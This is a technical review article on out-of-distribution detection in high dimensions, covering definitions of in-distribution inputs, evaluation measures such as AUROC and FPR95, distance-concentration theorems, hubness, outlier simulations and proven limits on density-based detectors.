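# The curse of dimensionality and whether an input lies within a model's training distribution

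## What it means for an input to lie within the training distribution

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier trained on photographs of animals will return the name of an animal even when given an X-ray of a human hand, because its list has no label for "none of these". The network's last layer computes one number for each class, a function called softmax turns those numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the largest share. That share can be large even when the picture belongs to none of the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may label an aeroplane with confidence if the aeroplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

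Any trained network is a formula that accepts every input of the right size. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) note in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the process behind the data covers only part of the space on which the network operates, so a user can feed pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. This is why a separate check is wanted on whether an input lies within the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples are usually assumed to come. An input from some other distribution is called out-of-distribution, or OOD, and one from the training distribution is called in-distribution.

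D'Angelo and Henning hold that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and that without one nobody can derive guarantees for methods that detect such inputs. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn that using the term loosely may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

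### Four meanings

"Within the training distribution" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the input came from the same random process as the training examples, or that it lies where the probability density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around x, is high. It can also mean that the input lies in the support, the region where the density is above zero and the process can therefore produce examples. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) is about predictions for inputs outside the support. Finally, it can mean that the input is close to some training example.

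For many inputs these agree, but a very small example is enough to separate them. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, take training examples that are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that a model has learned this density perfectly. A foreign source then sends numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1. The average log density of an input X under the model is

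E[log p(X)] = −½ log 2π − ½ E[X²].

For genuine inputs, E[X²] is 1 and the average log density is −1.42. For foreign inputs, E[X²] is 0.01 and the average is −0.92, so the foreign inputs have the higher density on average. They also lie in the support, and with a decent number of training examples they all have close neighbours, so they fall outside the training distribution only in the sense that they come from a different source.

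If the training distribution is a standard normal, the number 4 can come from it, but only about one draw in 16,000 lands that far from zero or farther. Its density is low, and in a training set of a thousand numbers the nearest example will usually be more than half a unit away. An input can also be close to training examples but outside the distribution's support. If a distribution never produces anything above 3, then 3.001 lies outside its support, though a large training set will contain an example very close to it.

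An input can have high density without a close neighbour in the training data, but this takes many dimensions. In a standard normal distribution over d coordinates, the density is greatest at the centre, yet nearly all samples fall in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from it, which is about 55 for d = 3,072. The centre is therefore the densest input but has no training example near it. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024), a set of university course notes, calculates that the region where the density is at least half its maximum holds 76% of the probability in one dimension and 50% in two. The same formula gives less than 0.1% in ten. The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set, and it need not include the point of highest density.

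Another weakness of density as a criterion is that it depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a quantity x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every value has density 1. If we record its square instead, the inputs are the same, but the value that was 0.1 now has nine times the density of the value that was 0.9. Rescaling the brightness of pixels has the same kind of effect on images. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) prefers the support for this reason, since no invertible change of coordinates moves a point into or out of it.

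The support also has problems. The support of a standard normal distribution is the whole number line, so even a million counts as inside. Nor can the support be determined from a finite training set. A thousand examples are a thousand isolated points, and someone has to choose a rule for filling the gaps, such as taking the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points.

### What a single input can show

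Of the four meanings, most people have a common source in mind, but a single input isn't enough to establish one. The number 0.05 is compatible with the training distribution in the example above, with the foreign distribution, and with a source that sends 0.05 every time. From the number and the model, we can compute only how surprising that number would be if it had come from the training distribution. Statisticians reject a hypothesis when the data would be very surprising under it, and Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable basis for calling an input an outlier. But a rare input from the training distribution can also be an outlier, and an input from elsewhere may not be one.

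To get from surprise to a probability one needs two more things: the density p_out of the foreign source, and the share α of inputs that come from it. Zhang and Wischik write LR for the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) and obtain, for the probability that x is foreign,

1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α · LR)).

In the example, with a foreign standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio at x = 0 is 10. If one input in a hundred is foreign, an input of 0 has a 9% probability of being foreign. If half of the inputs are foreign, the probability rises to 91%, even though the input and the model are the same. For an unexpected X-ray, nobody knows α or p_out, so methods have to substitute something for them, explicitly or implicitly.

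It is much easier to tell whether a batch of inputs comes from the training distribution than whether a single input does. Suppose twenty numbers in a row all lie within 0.3 of zero. None is unusual on its own, but the training distribution would produce such a run about three times in ten trillion, and the foreign source would produce one about 95% of the time. D'Angelo and Henning similarly note that a criterion based on the typical set has to be applied to sets of inputs, not individual ones. A deployed model often has to assess inputs one at a time, so it lacks this advantage.

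Whether an input came from the training distribution is also a separate question from whether the prediction is right. A blurred photograph of a dog may belong to the training distribution but contain too little information for anyone to tell the breed. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a cartoon of a cat, even though the cartoon is outside its training distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that runtime monitors, components that try to catch unsafe predictions before they do harm, should be judged by how well they discard wrong predictions. In its experiments, very good OOD detection results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD inputs did not reveal which was best at catching errors. This is a strong reason not to use OOD detection alone as a safety test, but a weaker reason to abandon it. When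 an animal classifier is given an X-ray, no available label is correct, so the only useful thing a monitor can do is recognise that the input is foreign.

### Scores, thresholds and the two usual measures

A detector scores each input and labels it out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score falls below a threshold. The score might be the largest softmax probability, the density under a fitted model, or the negative distance to the nearest training example. Researchers test a detector on a mix of inputs that they know to be in-distribution or OOD. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five OOD inputs score 0.75, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1.

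With the threshold at 0.5, the detector accepts four of the five in-distribution inputs and wrongly accepts one of the five OOD inputs. These figures depend on an arbitrary threshold, so researchers prefer measures that do not require choosing one. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Here the in-distribution input scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs (five each for 0.9 and 0.8, four each for 0.7 and 0.6, and two for 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.80. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

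FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3. Three of the five OOD inputs then pass, giving an FPR95 of 60%. The same ten scores give a tolerable-sounding AUROC of 0.80, and most of the difference is due to one low-scoring in-distribution input. If that input had scored 0.5 instead of 0.3, the AUROC would have risen only to 0.88, while the FPR95 would have fallen to 20%.

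Both figures also depend on which OOD inputs the researchers chose. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, in which inputs belong to classes the model has never seen, from covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the style changes, as from photographs to cartoons or from handwriting to type. Researchers also classify OOD inputs by how much they resemble the training data. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an image of a fox is near-OOD and an X-ray is far-OOD. There is no sharp line between near and far, and a detector that does well on X-rays may do badly on foxes.

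### Dimension, and Bellman's curse

The examples so far have mostly used one number per input, but real inputs have many. The ambient dimension of a data set is the number of coordinates in which its examples are recorded. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has three brightness values per pixel and so 3,072 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. If a teapot is photographed at this size on a turntable, with the camera and lights fixed, every picture has 3,072 coordinates, but the angle of the turntable determines them all, so the pictures lie along a curve. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data such as photographs similarly lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, whose dimension is far below the ambient one. If this holds, it further complicates the four meanings. A surface has no volume, so data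 lying exactly on it have no ordinary density in the ambient space, and almost any disturbance moves an input off the support. D'Angelo and Henning question whether a slightly noisy photograph should count as OOD, even though the noise will probably carry it off the manifold.

Richard Bellman founded dynamic programming, a method that solves a decision problem of many steps by working out the best achievable result from every possible state. Ellis traces the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" to the preface of a 1956 technical report. After remarking there that a solution is far from routine when there are many variables, Bellman wrote, "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'." The difficulty was storage. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) explain in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that a table of a function of N variables, with M possible values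 for each, needs M^N entries. With three variables and a hundred values for each, the table needs a million entries, more than the computers of the day could hold.

The same count applies to training data. Cut each axis into ten equal parts. One coordinate gives ten cells, two give a hundred, and d coordinates give 10^d. A million examples can occupy at most a million cells. For d = 6 that could be every cell there is. For d = 12 there are a trillion, and the examples occupy at most a millionth of them. If the data were spread evenly, a fresh input from the very same distribution would land in an occupied cell at most once in a million times, and a detector that demanded a training example in the same cell would reject practically everything, genuine inputs included. For a 32 by 32 colour image the number of cells has 3,073 digits. (Distance concentration, the tendency of distances from a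 point to become nearly equal, relative to their size, as the dimension grows, is a separate difficulty.)

An even spread is the worst case, however. Bellman and Dreyfus had already proposed a way around it, which was to store the coefficients of an approximating polynomial instead of the table. For five variables, the table needs ten billion entries, while a polynomial of degree five needs 252 coefficients. This works only because the functions in question are smooth enough for a polynomial to fit. The manifold hypothesis offers a similar reduction for data. If three coordinates are enough to describe the examples, cutting each into tenths gives a thousand cells, and a million examples put about a thousand in each, however many pixels the pictures have. If it takes thirty coordinates, there are 10^30 cells, and a million examples leave nearly all of them empty.

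## Theorems and simulations on distances in high dimensions

The most direct check on an input is to measure how far it lies from the training examples, and distance concentration does not rule this out. *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proved that under broad conditions, a query's nearest and farthest data points become almost equally distant from it as the number of dimensions grows. This is a problem for a database user who submits a picture and wants the most similar stored picture back, because if all the stored pictures are about equally far away, the choice among them is close to arbitrary. A detector only needs to determine whether an input lies farther from the training examples than genuine inputs do, which the theorem leaves possible.

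### The concentration theorem

Take a fixed number n of data points, drawn independently from one distribution, and a query drawn independently of them, from the same distribution or another. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point, D_min the distance to the nearest point and D_max the distance to the farthest. Choose any positive power p. (For ordinary Euclidean distance p = 2 is convenient, because the squared distance is a sum over coordinates.) The theorem assumes that as the dimension d grows,

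Var(D^p / E[D^p]) → 0,

so the spread of the distances becomes negligible next to their size. It follows that for every ε > 0, however small,

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min) → 1.

To prove this, call the ratio in the condition V. Its mean is 1 by construction and its variance goes to zero by assumption. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that V differs from 1 by more than δ is at most Var(V)/δ², which also goes to zero. There are n such ratios, one for each data point, and the probability that any of them differs from 1 by more than δ is at most n times as large, which still goes to zero because n is fixed. So with probability approaching 1, the smallest and largest ratios both lie within δ of 1, and a small enough δ makes D_max/D_min as close to 1 as one likes. (Beyer and colleagues take the last step with Slutsky's theorem, a general result on limits of random variables.) The proof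 uses no geometry, so applying the theorem to a given kind of data only requires checking that the data meets the condition.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution meet this condition. If every coordinate is standard normal, the squared distance between two points has mean 2d and variance 8d, so the variance in the condition is 2/d. For d = 3,072, the size of a 32 by 32 colour image, two points lie about 78.4 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Among a thousand examples, the nearest to a typical query is about 75.6 away and the farthest is about 81.2 away, or about 7% farther.

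The coordinates don't have to be independent. Beyer and colleagues also build data in which each coordinate is half the previous one plus fresh noise, so that every coordinate correlates with every other, and the condition still holds. It holds even when the i-th coordinate is normal with variance 1/i, so that later coordinates contribute less and less to the distance. But the relative spread of distances then shrinks much more slowly than it does with equal variances. At d = 3,072, squared distances have a relative spread of 2.6% if all variances are equal, but 21% if the variances fall off as 1/i, the same as with 45 equal-variance coordinates. Knowing that the limit exists is therefore a poor guide to what happens at any particular dimension.

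To see how fast the effect appears as dimensions are added, Beyer and colleagues generated a million points, ran a thousand queries and averaged D_max/D_min. For uniform data in one dimension, the ratio was around ten million. At ten dimensions it was six orders of magnitude smaller, and at twenty the farthest point was only four times as far as the nearest. They concluded that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. The correlated data gave almost the same results as the uniform data.

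Beyer and colleagues also tested real data, using colour histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 85% of queries, more than half the images were over three times as far away as the nearest one. This is considerably more contrast than the uniform simulations would suggest for 64 dimensions, though Beyer and colleagues stress that it is still far less than in two or three.

### When distances keep their contrast

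The simplest exception is a data set in which each point's coordinates are all equal. The points then lie on a diagonal line, and adding coordinates multiplies every distance by the same factor, so D_max/D_min stays the same. In a less extreme case, every coordinate is computed from the same two random numbers, and the data lie on a plane. In simulations by Beyer and colleagues, such data kept the contrast of one- or two-dimensional data up to a hundred coordinates.

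Clusters are a second exception, and a more relevant one for classifiers. If the data form tight, well-separated groups and the query falls inside one of them, that group is clearly nearer than the rest. Distances within the group still concentrate, so looking for its nearest member makes little sense. If the query may fall outside every group, the theorem applies to the choice of the nearest group. This is bad for search but useful for detection, because only a genuine input has one group much nearer than the others.

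Beyer and colleagues showed that the variance condition is sufficient for the contrast to vanish. Ten years later, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*: the contrast vanishes only if the condition holds. They assume a sample large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. If D_max/D_min tends to 1, every D^p divided by the mean must also tend to 1, and the variance of that ratio must tend to zero. The last step also requires that rare, enormous distances don't account for the variance on their own, which they normally can't in bounded data such as pixel values. So if the relative variance stays above zero as the dimension grows, the contrast does not vanish.

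Durrant and Kabán then ask which realistic data escape. They study linear latent variable models, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. Suppose there is one standard normal factor, the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and a share r of the coordinates carries the factor with weight 1 while the others contain only noise. Their formula for the limiting relative variance of the squared length becomes

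2 / (1 + 1/r)².

With r = 1 this is 0.5, and distances stay well spread however many coordinates there are. It falls to 0.017 with r = 0.1 and to 0.0002 with r = 0.01. If the number of coordinates that carry the factor stays fixed while the total grows, r goes to zero and the distances concentrate. For distances to stay spread out, the number of relevant coordinates generally has to grow as fast as the total.

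The number of hidden factors does not by itself determine whether distances concentrate. In one of their simulations, up to a thousand independent factors contributed to overlapping sets of coordinates with positive weights, and the distances did not concentrate. When the weights of different factors were orthogonal, which leaves the coordinates only sparsely correlated, the distances concentrated as the number of factors grew. A low dimension, by some definitions, does not prevent concentration either. Beyer and colleagues point out that the corners of a high-dimensional cube have fractal dimension zero, because there are finitely many of them, yet points drawn from those corners are a worse case for nearest neighbours than points spread evenly through the cube.

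Durrant and Kabán tested real data by comparing measurements of gene activity with collections of text. In a set of 25 tumour samples with 9,857 measurements each, every sample had half of the others within 1.29 times the distance to its nearest neighbour (1.67 times the squared distance). Earlier work had found this set exceptionally hard to classify. Distances varied much more in a collection of 1,740 conference papers with 13,649 word counts each. Durrant and Kabán attribute the difference to most words carrying some information about a document's subject, while most genes are irrelevant to a given disease. That is plausible, but the size of the data sets also affects the comparison. The gene sets have between 25 and 72 samples, and nearest neighbours are farther away in a small data set whatever the data are like.

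### Other norms and more data

Euclidean distance squares the coordinate differences, adds them and takes the square root. Several researchers have hoped to avoid concentration by using a power other than 2. *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Houle, Kriegel and colleagues, 2010) summarises earlier findings that high powers lose contrast fastest, the sum of absolute differences (power 1) loses it more slowly, and powers below 1 can have more contrast still.

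Measuring distance with power 1 instead of power 2 tended to increase contrast only modestly in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012). The paper defines contrast as the average distance from a query divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour, so a value of 1 means no contrast. On three of four sets of image features, the change raised contrast from 1.78 to 1.83, from 4.23 to 4.78 and from 1.66 to 1.90. On the fourth, it lowered contrast from 4.81 to 3.19. Contrast varied far more between data sets than between norms.

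More training data also increases contrast, but slowly. An approximate formula for contrast at a finite dimension, derived by Junfeng He and colleagues, gives about 1.04 for a thousand examples with 3,072 independent normal coordinates and 1.07 for a million. Sparse data, in which most coordinates of most examples are zero, keep more contrast than dense data of the same dimension.

### The thin shell

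Concentration also makes genuine inputs predictable, and a detector can exploit this. Standard normal samples fall in a thin shell, and the squares of their d coordinates give its thickness. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean d and variance 2d. Taking the square root gives a norm of about √d, with a standard deviation of

√(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71,

whatever the dimension. For d = 3,072 the norm is 55.4, give or take 0.7. The radius of the shell grows with the dimension but its thickness doesn't, so a genuine new input has a norm that one can predict to within about 1%.

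If a foreign source sends inputs whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, no single coordinate looks odd. But the norm is about 61.0, almost eight standard deviations too large, and the distance to a typical training example is 82.4 instead of 78.4. For both the foreign and the genuine input, the nearest and farthest training examples are almost equally far away, as the theorem implies. The two sets of distances concentrate around different values, so a detector can easily tell them apart.

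By the same arithmetic, an input at the centre of the shell lies 55.4 from a typical example, while two examples lie 78.4 from each other. A rule that rejects only distant inputs will therefore accept the input at the centre, even though no examples lie near it.

A less extreme version of this happens inside the training set. A point two standard deviations inside the shell, with a norm of 54.0, is about one unit closer than average to every other point. That is more than the standard deviation of the distances from a given query, so the point will be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, call such points hubs. They drew 10,000 uniform points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another. This count averages five by definition. In three dimensions no point's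 count exceeded about a dozen, but in a hundred dimensions some exceeded a hundred. The correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean went from −0.02 in three dimensions to −0.87 in a hundred.

In 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that the skewness of these counts correlated more strongly with the estimated intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the ambient dimension (0.62). The hubs in these data sets tended to lie near the centre of a cluster, not the centre of the whole data set. Unlike hubs, some genuine points happen to lie slightly outside the shell, far from all other points, and appear on almost no other point's list of nearest neighbours. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest neighbours gives these points poor scores, so they will cause some of its false alarms.

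### A difference in some of the coordinates

The foreign source with standard deviation 1.1 differed from the training distribution in every coordinate. Most differences are not so obliging. Suppose that an input is genuine except that s of its d coordinates have moved by an amount a. A coordinate that moves by a has an expected square of 1 + a² instead of 1, so the squared norm rises by s·a² on average. Among genuine inputs the squared norm varies with a standard deviation of √(2d). Detection by norm depends on the ratio

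s·a² / √(2d).

The three cases below use a = 2, which moves each affected coordinate by two standard deviations. The AUROC values are normal approximations that also account for the larger spread of the foreign inputs.

| Coordinates that differ (s) | All coordinates (d) | Average rise | Spread | Rise in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 14.1 | 28 | 1.00 |
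| 5 | 100 | 20 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3,072 | 20 | 78.4 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The input is equally foreign in the last two rows, which differ only in the number of coordinates where it is ordinary. Each ordinary coordinate adds noise to the sum but no signal. Someone who knew which five coordinates to check could ignore the rest and would see a rise of 6.3 standard deviations.

High dimension does not by itself make a foreign input harder to detect. With a = 2, reaching three standard deviations takes 11 coordinates out of 100, or 59 out of 3,072. The number needed grows only as √d, so the share needed falls from 11% to 2%. More dimensions therefore make a foreign input easier to detect if it differs from the training data in a constant share of its coordinates, but harder if it differs in a constant number.

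Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) find the same √d in a different problem in *The Curse Revisited*. They take a point x, a true near neighbour y and a more distant point z, add independent noise to every coordinate of all three, and ask whether x remains closer to y than to z. The noise in the difference between the two squared distances grows as √d. The probability that x remains closer to y tends to 1 if the true difference grows faster than √d, and to one half if it grows more slowly.

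To test this, they placed x and y at the origin and set the i-th coordinate of z to i^(−1/α), so that a larger α means a stronger signal. The two regimes meet at α = 4. They ran the simulation in up to 10,000 dimensions, with 5,000 draws of noise. With α at 5 or 6, the point nearest to x was increasingly likely to be its true neighbour, y, as the dimension grew. This happened even though the relative contrast among the noisy points went to zero, which is usually taken to mean that neighbours are meaningless. With α below 4, whether y or z was nearer to x became random.

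Compressing the data first did not reliably help. Vandaele and colleagues tried six methods of dimensionality reduction on noisy points along a line. As the dimension grew, the methods generally improved when α was above 4 and deteriorated when it was below 4. The exception was a small neural network that had trouble converging in high dimensions. Larger samples delayed the deterioration for some methods, including principal component analysis.

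### Planted outliers

In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) complain that people use "curse of dimensionality" indiscriminately for several distinct problems, including distance concentration and irrelevant attributes that hide the relevant ones. Their 2012 tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, uses simulations to separate these two problems.

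The basic data set is a sample of points with independent coordinates, either uniform between 0 and 1 or standard normal, in 1 to 1,000 dimensions. The sample has 100,000 points in the tutorial and 10,000 in Schubert's (2013) *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, which describes the same experiments. The first outlier score of interest is the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, divided by √d so that scores are comparable across different numbers of dimensions d. The second is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely the data surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. An LOF near 1 is ordinary, and a larger value suggests an outlier.

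When the data contain no outlier, both scores concentrate. As the dimension grows, even the most extreme points approach the average, and LOF tends to 1 for every point. This does not show that distance-based detection fails in high dimensions because, as Schubert notes, all the points come from the same source and there is nothing to detect.

The next experiment adds a single outlier, with the value 0.9 in every coordinate of the uniform data or 2 in every coordinate of the normal data. In one dimension the outlier can't be identified, since one uniform number in ten is above 0.9. It stands out more as the dimension grows, and at 1,000 dimensions the largest distance between any two ordinary points was well below the smallest distance from any ordinary point to the outlier. After division by √d, two ordinary normal points lie 1.41 apart on average, while an ordinary point and the outlier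 lie 2.24 apart. For uniform data the averages are 0.41 and 0.49. The gaps between these averages stay the same as the dimension grows, while the scatter around them shrinks, so concentration makes the outlier easier to detect here.

In the last experiment the dimension stays at 100 and the number of relevant coordinates varies. The outlier takes its fixed value in the relevant coordinates and random values, like the other points, in the rest. With few relevant coordinates its LOF is similar to the ordinary scores, but it stands out as the number increases. By the earlier arithmetic, the outlier's average squared distance from the data should reach three standard deviations above the mean at about 14 relevant coordinates for normal data and 29 for uniform data. These numbers differ mostly because 2 is a more extreme value for a normal coordinate than 0.9 is for a uniform one. Schubert remarks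 that 1.28 would have been the fair equivalent for normal data.

Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration "per se is not the main problem" and that irrelevant attributes cause the damage. The calculation supports them. But a single outlier that deviates in the same way in a known number of independent coordinates is about the simplest kind of foreign input, and the simulations don't show how many coordinates of a real foreign input are relevant.

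Looking for the relevant coordinates is difficult too. The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* shows four two-dimensional views of one data set. One point is an outlier only in the first view, another only in the fourth, and the remaining two views contain no outliers. A detector would have to know which view to use for each input, and d coordinates have 2^d subsets. Searching through many of them produces false alarms. Zimek and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 independent normal coordinates, only 6.7% of genuine points stay within three standard deviations of the mean in every coordinate. For 3,072 coordinates, the same formula gives about one in 4,000. The search would also miss the input in the last row of the table, in which five coordinates moved by 2, because the most extreme of a genuine point's 3,072 coordinates is typically more than 3.5 from zero.

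### Rankings and thresholds

Houle and colleagues tested whether ranking points by distance still separates clusters when the contrast between distances is low. They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with 10 to 640 dimensions. In one series, every coordinate helped to define the clusters. In another, about half of the coordinates helped to define each cluster, and in a third, only the first ten were relevant and the rest were noise. The contrast between nearest and farthest points shrank with dimension in all three. For each point, they ranked all the others by distance and computed the AUROC, here the probability that a member of the same cluster ranks ahead of a non-member. When every coordinate was relevant, the ranking could improve as dimensions were added. With ten relevant coordinates out of 640, the average AUROC stayed below 0.6.

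They also tried replacing the distance between two points with the number of neighbours the points share, which uses only rankings. This improved the results considerably when the original distances already separated the clusters to some degree, but it could not recover clusters hidden by the noise.

A ranking can survive because it depends only on whether one distance is larger than another. Distances of 78.4 and 82.4 differ by only 5%, but if each varies by about 1, their order will nearly always be right. A test that uses a fixed radius is much more sensitive to small changes. In the normal data with d = 3,072, a sphere of radius 75 around a typical input will usually contain none of a thousand examples, and a sphere of radius 82 will contain all of them. In three dimensions, such a small change in radius would hardly matter. A radius that suits one number of dimensions is also useless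 for another, because distances grow as √d. For these reasons, Zimek and colleagues warn that outliers may rank correctly while the scores look virtually identical, and that choosing a boundary between them may be close to impossible.

The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if nobody has worked out where to set its threshold. The usual solution is to set the threshold as FPR95 does, so that 95% of genuine inputs pass, using inputs that were not in the training set. This removes the need to guess a radius, and it works as long as later genuine inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. In high dimensions that resemblance has to be close. If a new camera multiplies every coordinate by 1.05, a change that would affect few classifiers, the norm of a typical input with 3,072 normal coordinates goes from 55.4 to 58.2. That is an increase of almost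 four standard deviations, so the detector will reject nearly every input from the camera, while an input with five badly wrong coordinates still passes.

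## What has been proved about any detector

In the simulations above, particular scores failed, such as the norm or the distance to a neighbour, and a better score might avoid those failures. Other limits apply to every score, some even when the training distribution is known exactly.

### No detector works against every source

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that for any detector there is a foreign source on which it does no better than chance. A detector gives each input a single score, and many different inputs share the same score. A foreign source can therefore produce every score as often as the training distribution does, but with different relative frequencies among the inputs that share a score. At any threshold the detector then rejects the same share of genuine and foreign inputs,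 so its AUROC is 0.5. The proof requires only that the score does not completely identify the input.

In their example, the training distribution has two independent standard normal coordinates, and the score is the log density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Each foreign point is a genuine point moved onto the diagonal at the same distance from the centre. The foreign points all lie on one line, which no sample of genuine points would do, yet their densities have exactly the same distribution as those of genuine points. Checking whether the log density is close to its average, as tests based on the typical set do, doesn't help, because it too uses only the density.

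In the theorem, however, the source is chosen after the detector. A detector that computes the difference between the two coordinates would always detect the diagonal source, though it would miss some other source. So the theorem rules out a universal detector, but it does not show that foxes or X-rays are hard for any particular detector to recognize as foreign. A claim about how well a detector works is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the foreign inputs.

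A second limit is that no detector can perfectly separate foreign inputs from genuine ones if the foreign source can produce inputs that the training distribution also produces. In the earlier example, where genuine numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and foreign ones 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.94, and a detector reaches it by treating numbers near zero as foreign. Ranking by the true density treats those numbers as the most likely to be genuine and gets an AUROC of 0.06.

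A wrong model of the density can therefore detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. To test this on images, Zhang and colleagues needed a distribution whose density they knew, so they treated the distribution of a trained image generator, Glow, as the true one. They trained a second Glow briefly on 40,000 images generated by the first and used photographs of celebrities as OOD inputs. The true density achieved an AUROC of 0.96, and the second Glow's density achieved 0.98.

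### Bad models or overlapping distributions

Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely to be an error in the models than a property of the training distribution. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many draws. If so, its true density is zero. An alternative explanation is that house numbers do have a high density under the training distribution but fill so little volume that they practically never turn up, as with the centre of the thin shell.

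A model that generates good pictures can still rank foreign images above genuine ones, and a small error is enough to cause this. Suppose there are a million genuine images, all equally likely, and ten thousand foreign ones. A model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the foreign images and the other 99% evenly over the genuine ones. Each foreign image then has a probability of 1 in a million, and each genuine image 0.99 in a million. The model ranks every foreign image above every genuine one, even though 99% of the images it generates are genuine. The average log probability of genuine images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If there are just a hundred foreign images, an error of 0.01% is enough to make the two probabilities about equal.

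This shows only that bad estimation could explain the failure. There are many more ways to fill a picture with texture than to make it smooth, so there may well be far more possible photographs of animals than of house numbers, but nobody can count either set.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set consists of the sequences of tosses with about 75% heads. Replacing one of these with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. Being small and holding nearly all the probability therefore can't justify choosing the typical set over other sets.

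### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble goes beyond bad estimation. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density at the new point f(x) is

p(x) / |f′(x)|.

In several dimensions, the factor by which f stretches volume near x replaces |f′(x)|. Density falls where f stretches a region and rises where f squeezes it.

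Let X be a standard normal variable with density p, and let f be its cumulative distribution function, so that f(x) is the probability of drawing a number below x. The derivative of f is p(x), so the density of f(X) is p(x)/p(x) = 1 at every point. Under p, 0 has a density of 0.399 and 4 has a density of 0.00013, about 3,000 times lower. The function f maps them to 0.5 and 0.99997, which both have density 1. Because f is invertible, no information is lost, but density no longer gives any reason to call 4 the outlier. A typicality test can't separate the two points either, since every point now has exactly the average log density.

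The change of coordinates also changes distances. The numbers 3 and 4 are now 0.0013 apart, while 0 and 1 are 0.34 apart, so a detector that uses distance instead of density still depends on the choice of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce practically any ranking of the inputs by density, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Some generative models convert images into a standard normal distribution, but requiring that distribution does not by itself determine which images end up near the centre.

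Le Lan and Dinh argue that a choice of coordinates can make a detector fail even when nobody intends it to, because cameras and image formats already transform the data for other purposes. They construct an image with a few white pixels among many black ones. The black shades fill a thousand times the volume of the white ones, which lowers the density of black to that of white. A dark grey that is hard to distinguish from black has the lowest density, so a perfect density model would flag the grey pixels and accept the white ones.

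One remedy is to divide the density by that of a second, background distribution. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing where out-of-distribution inputs come from.

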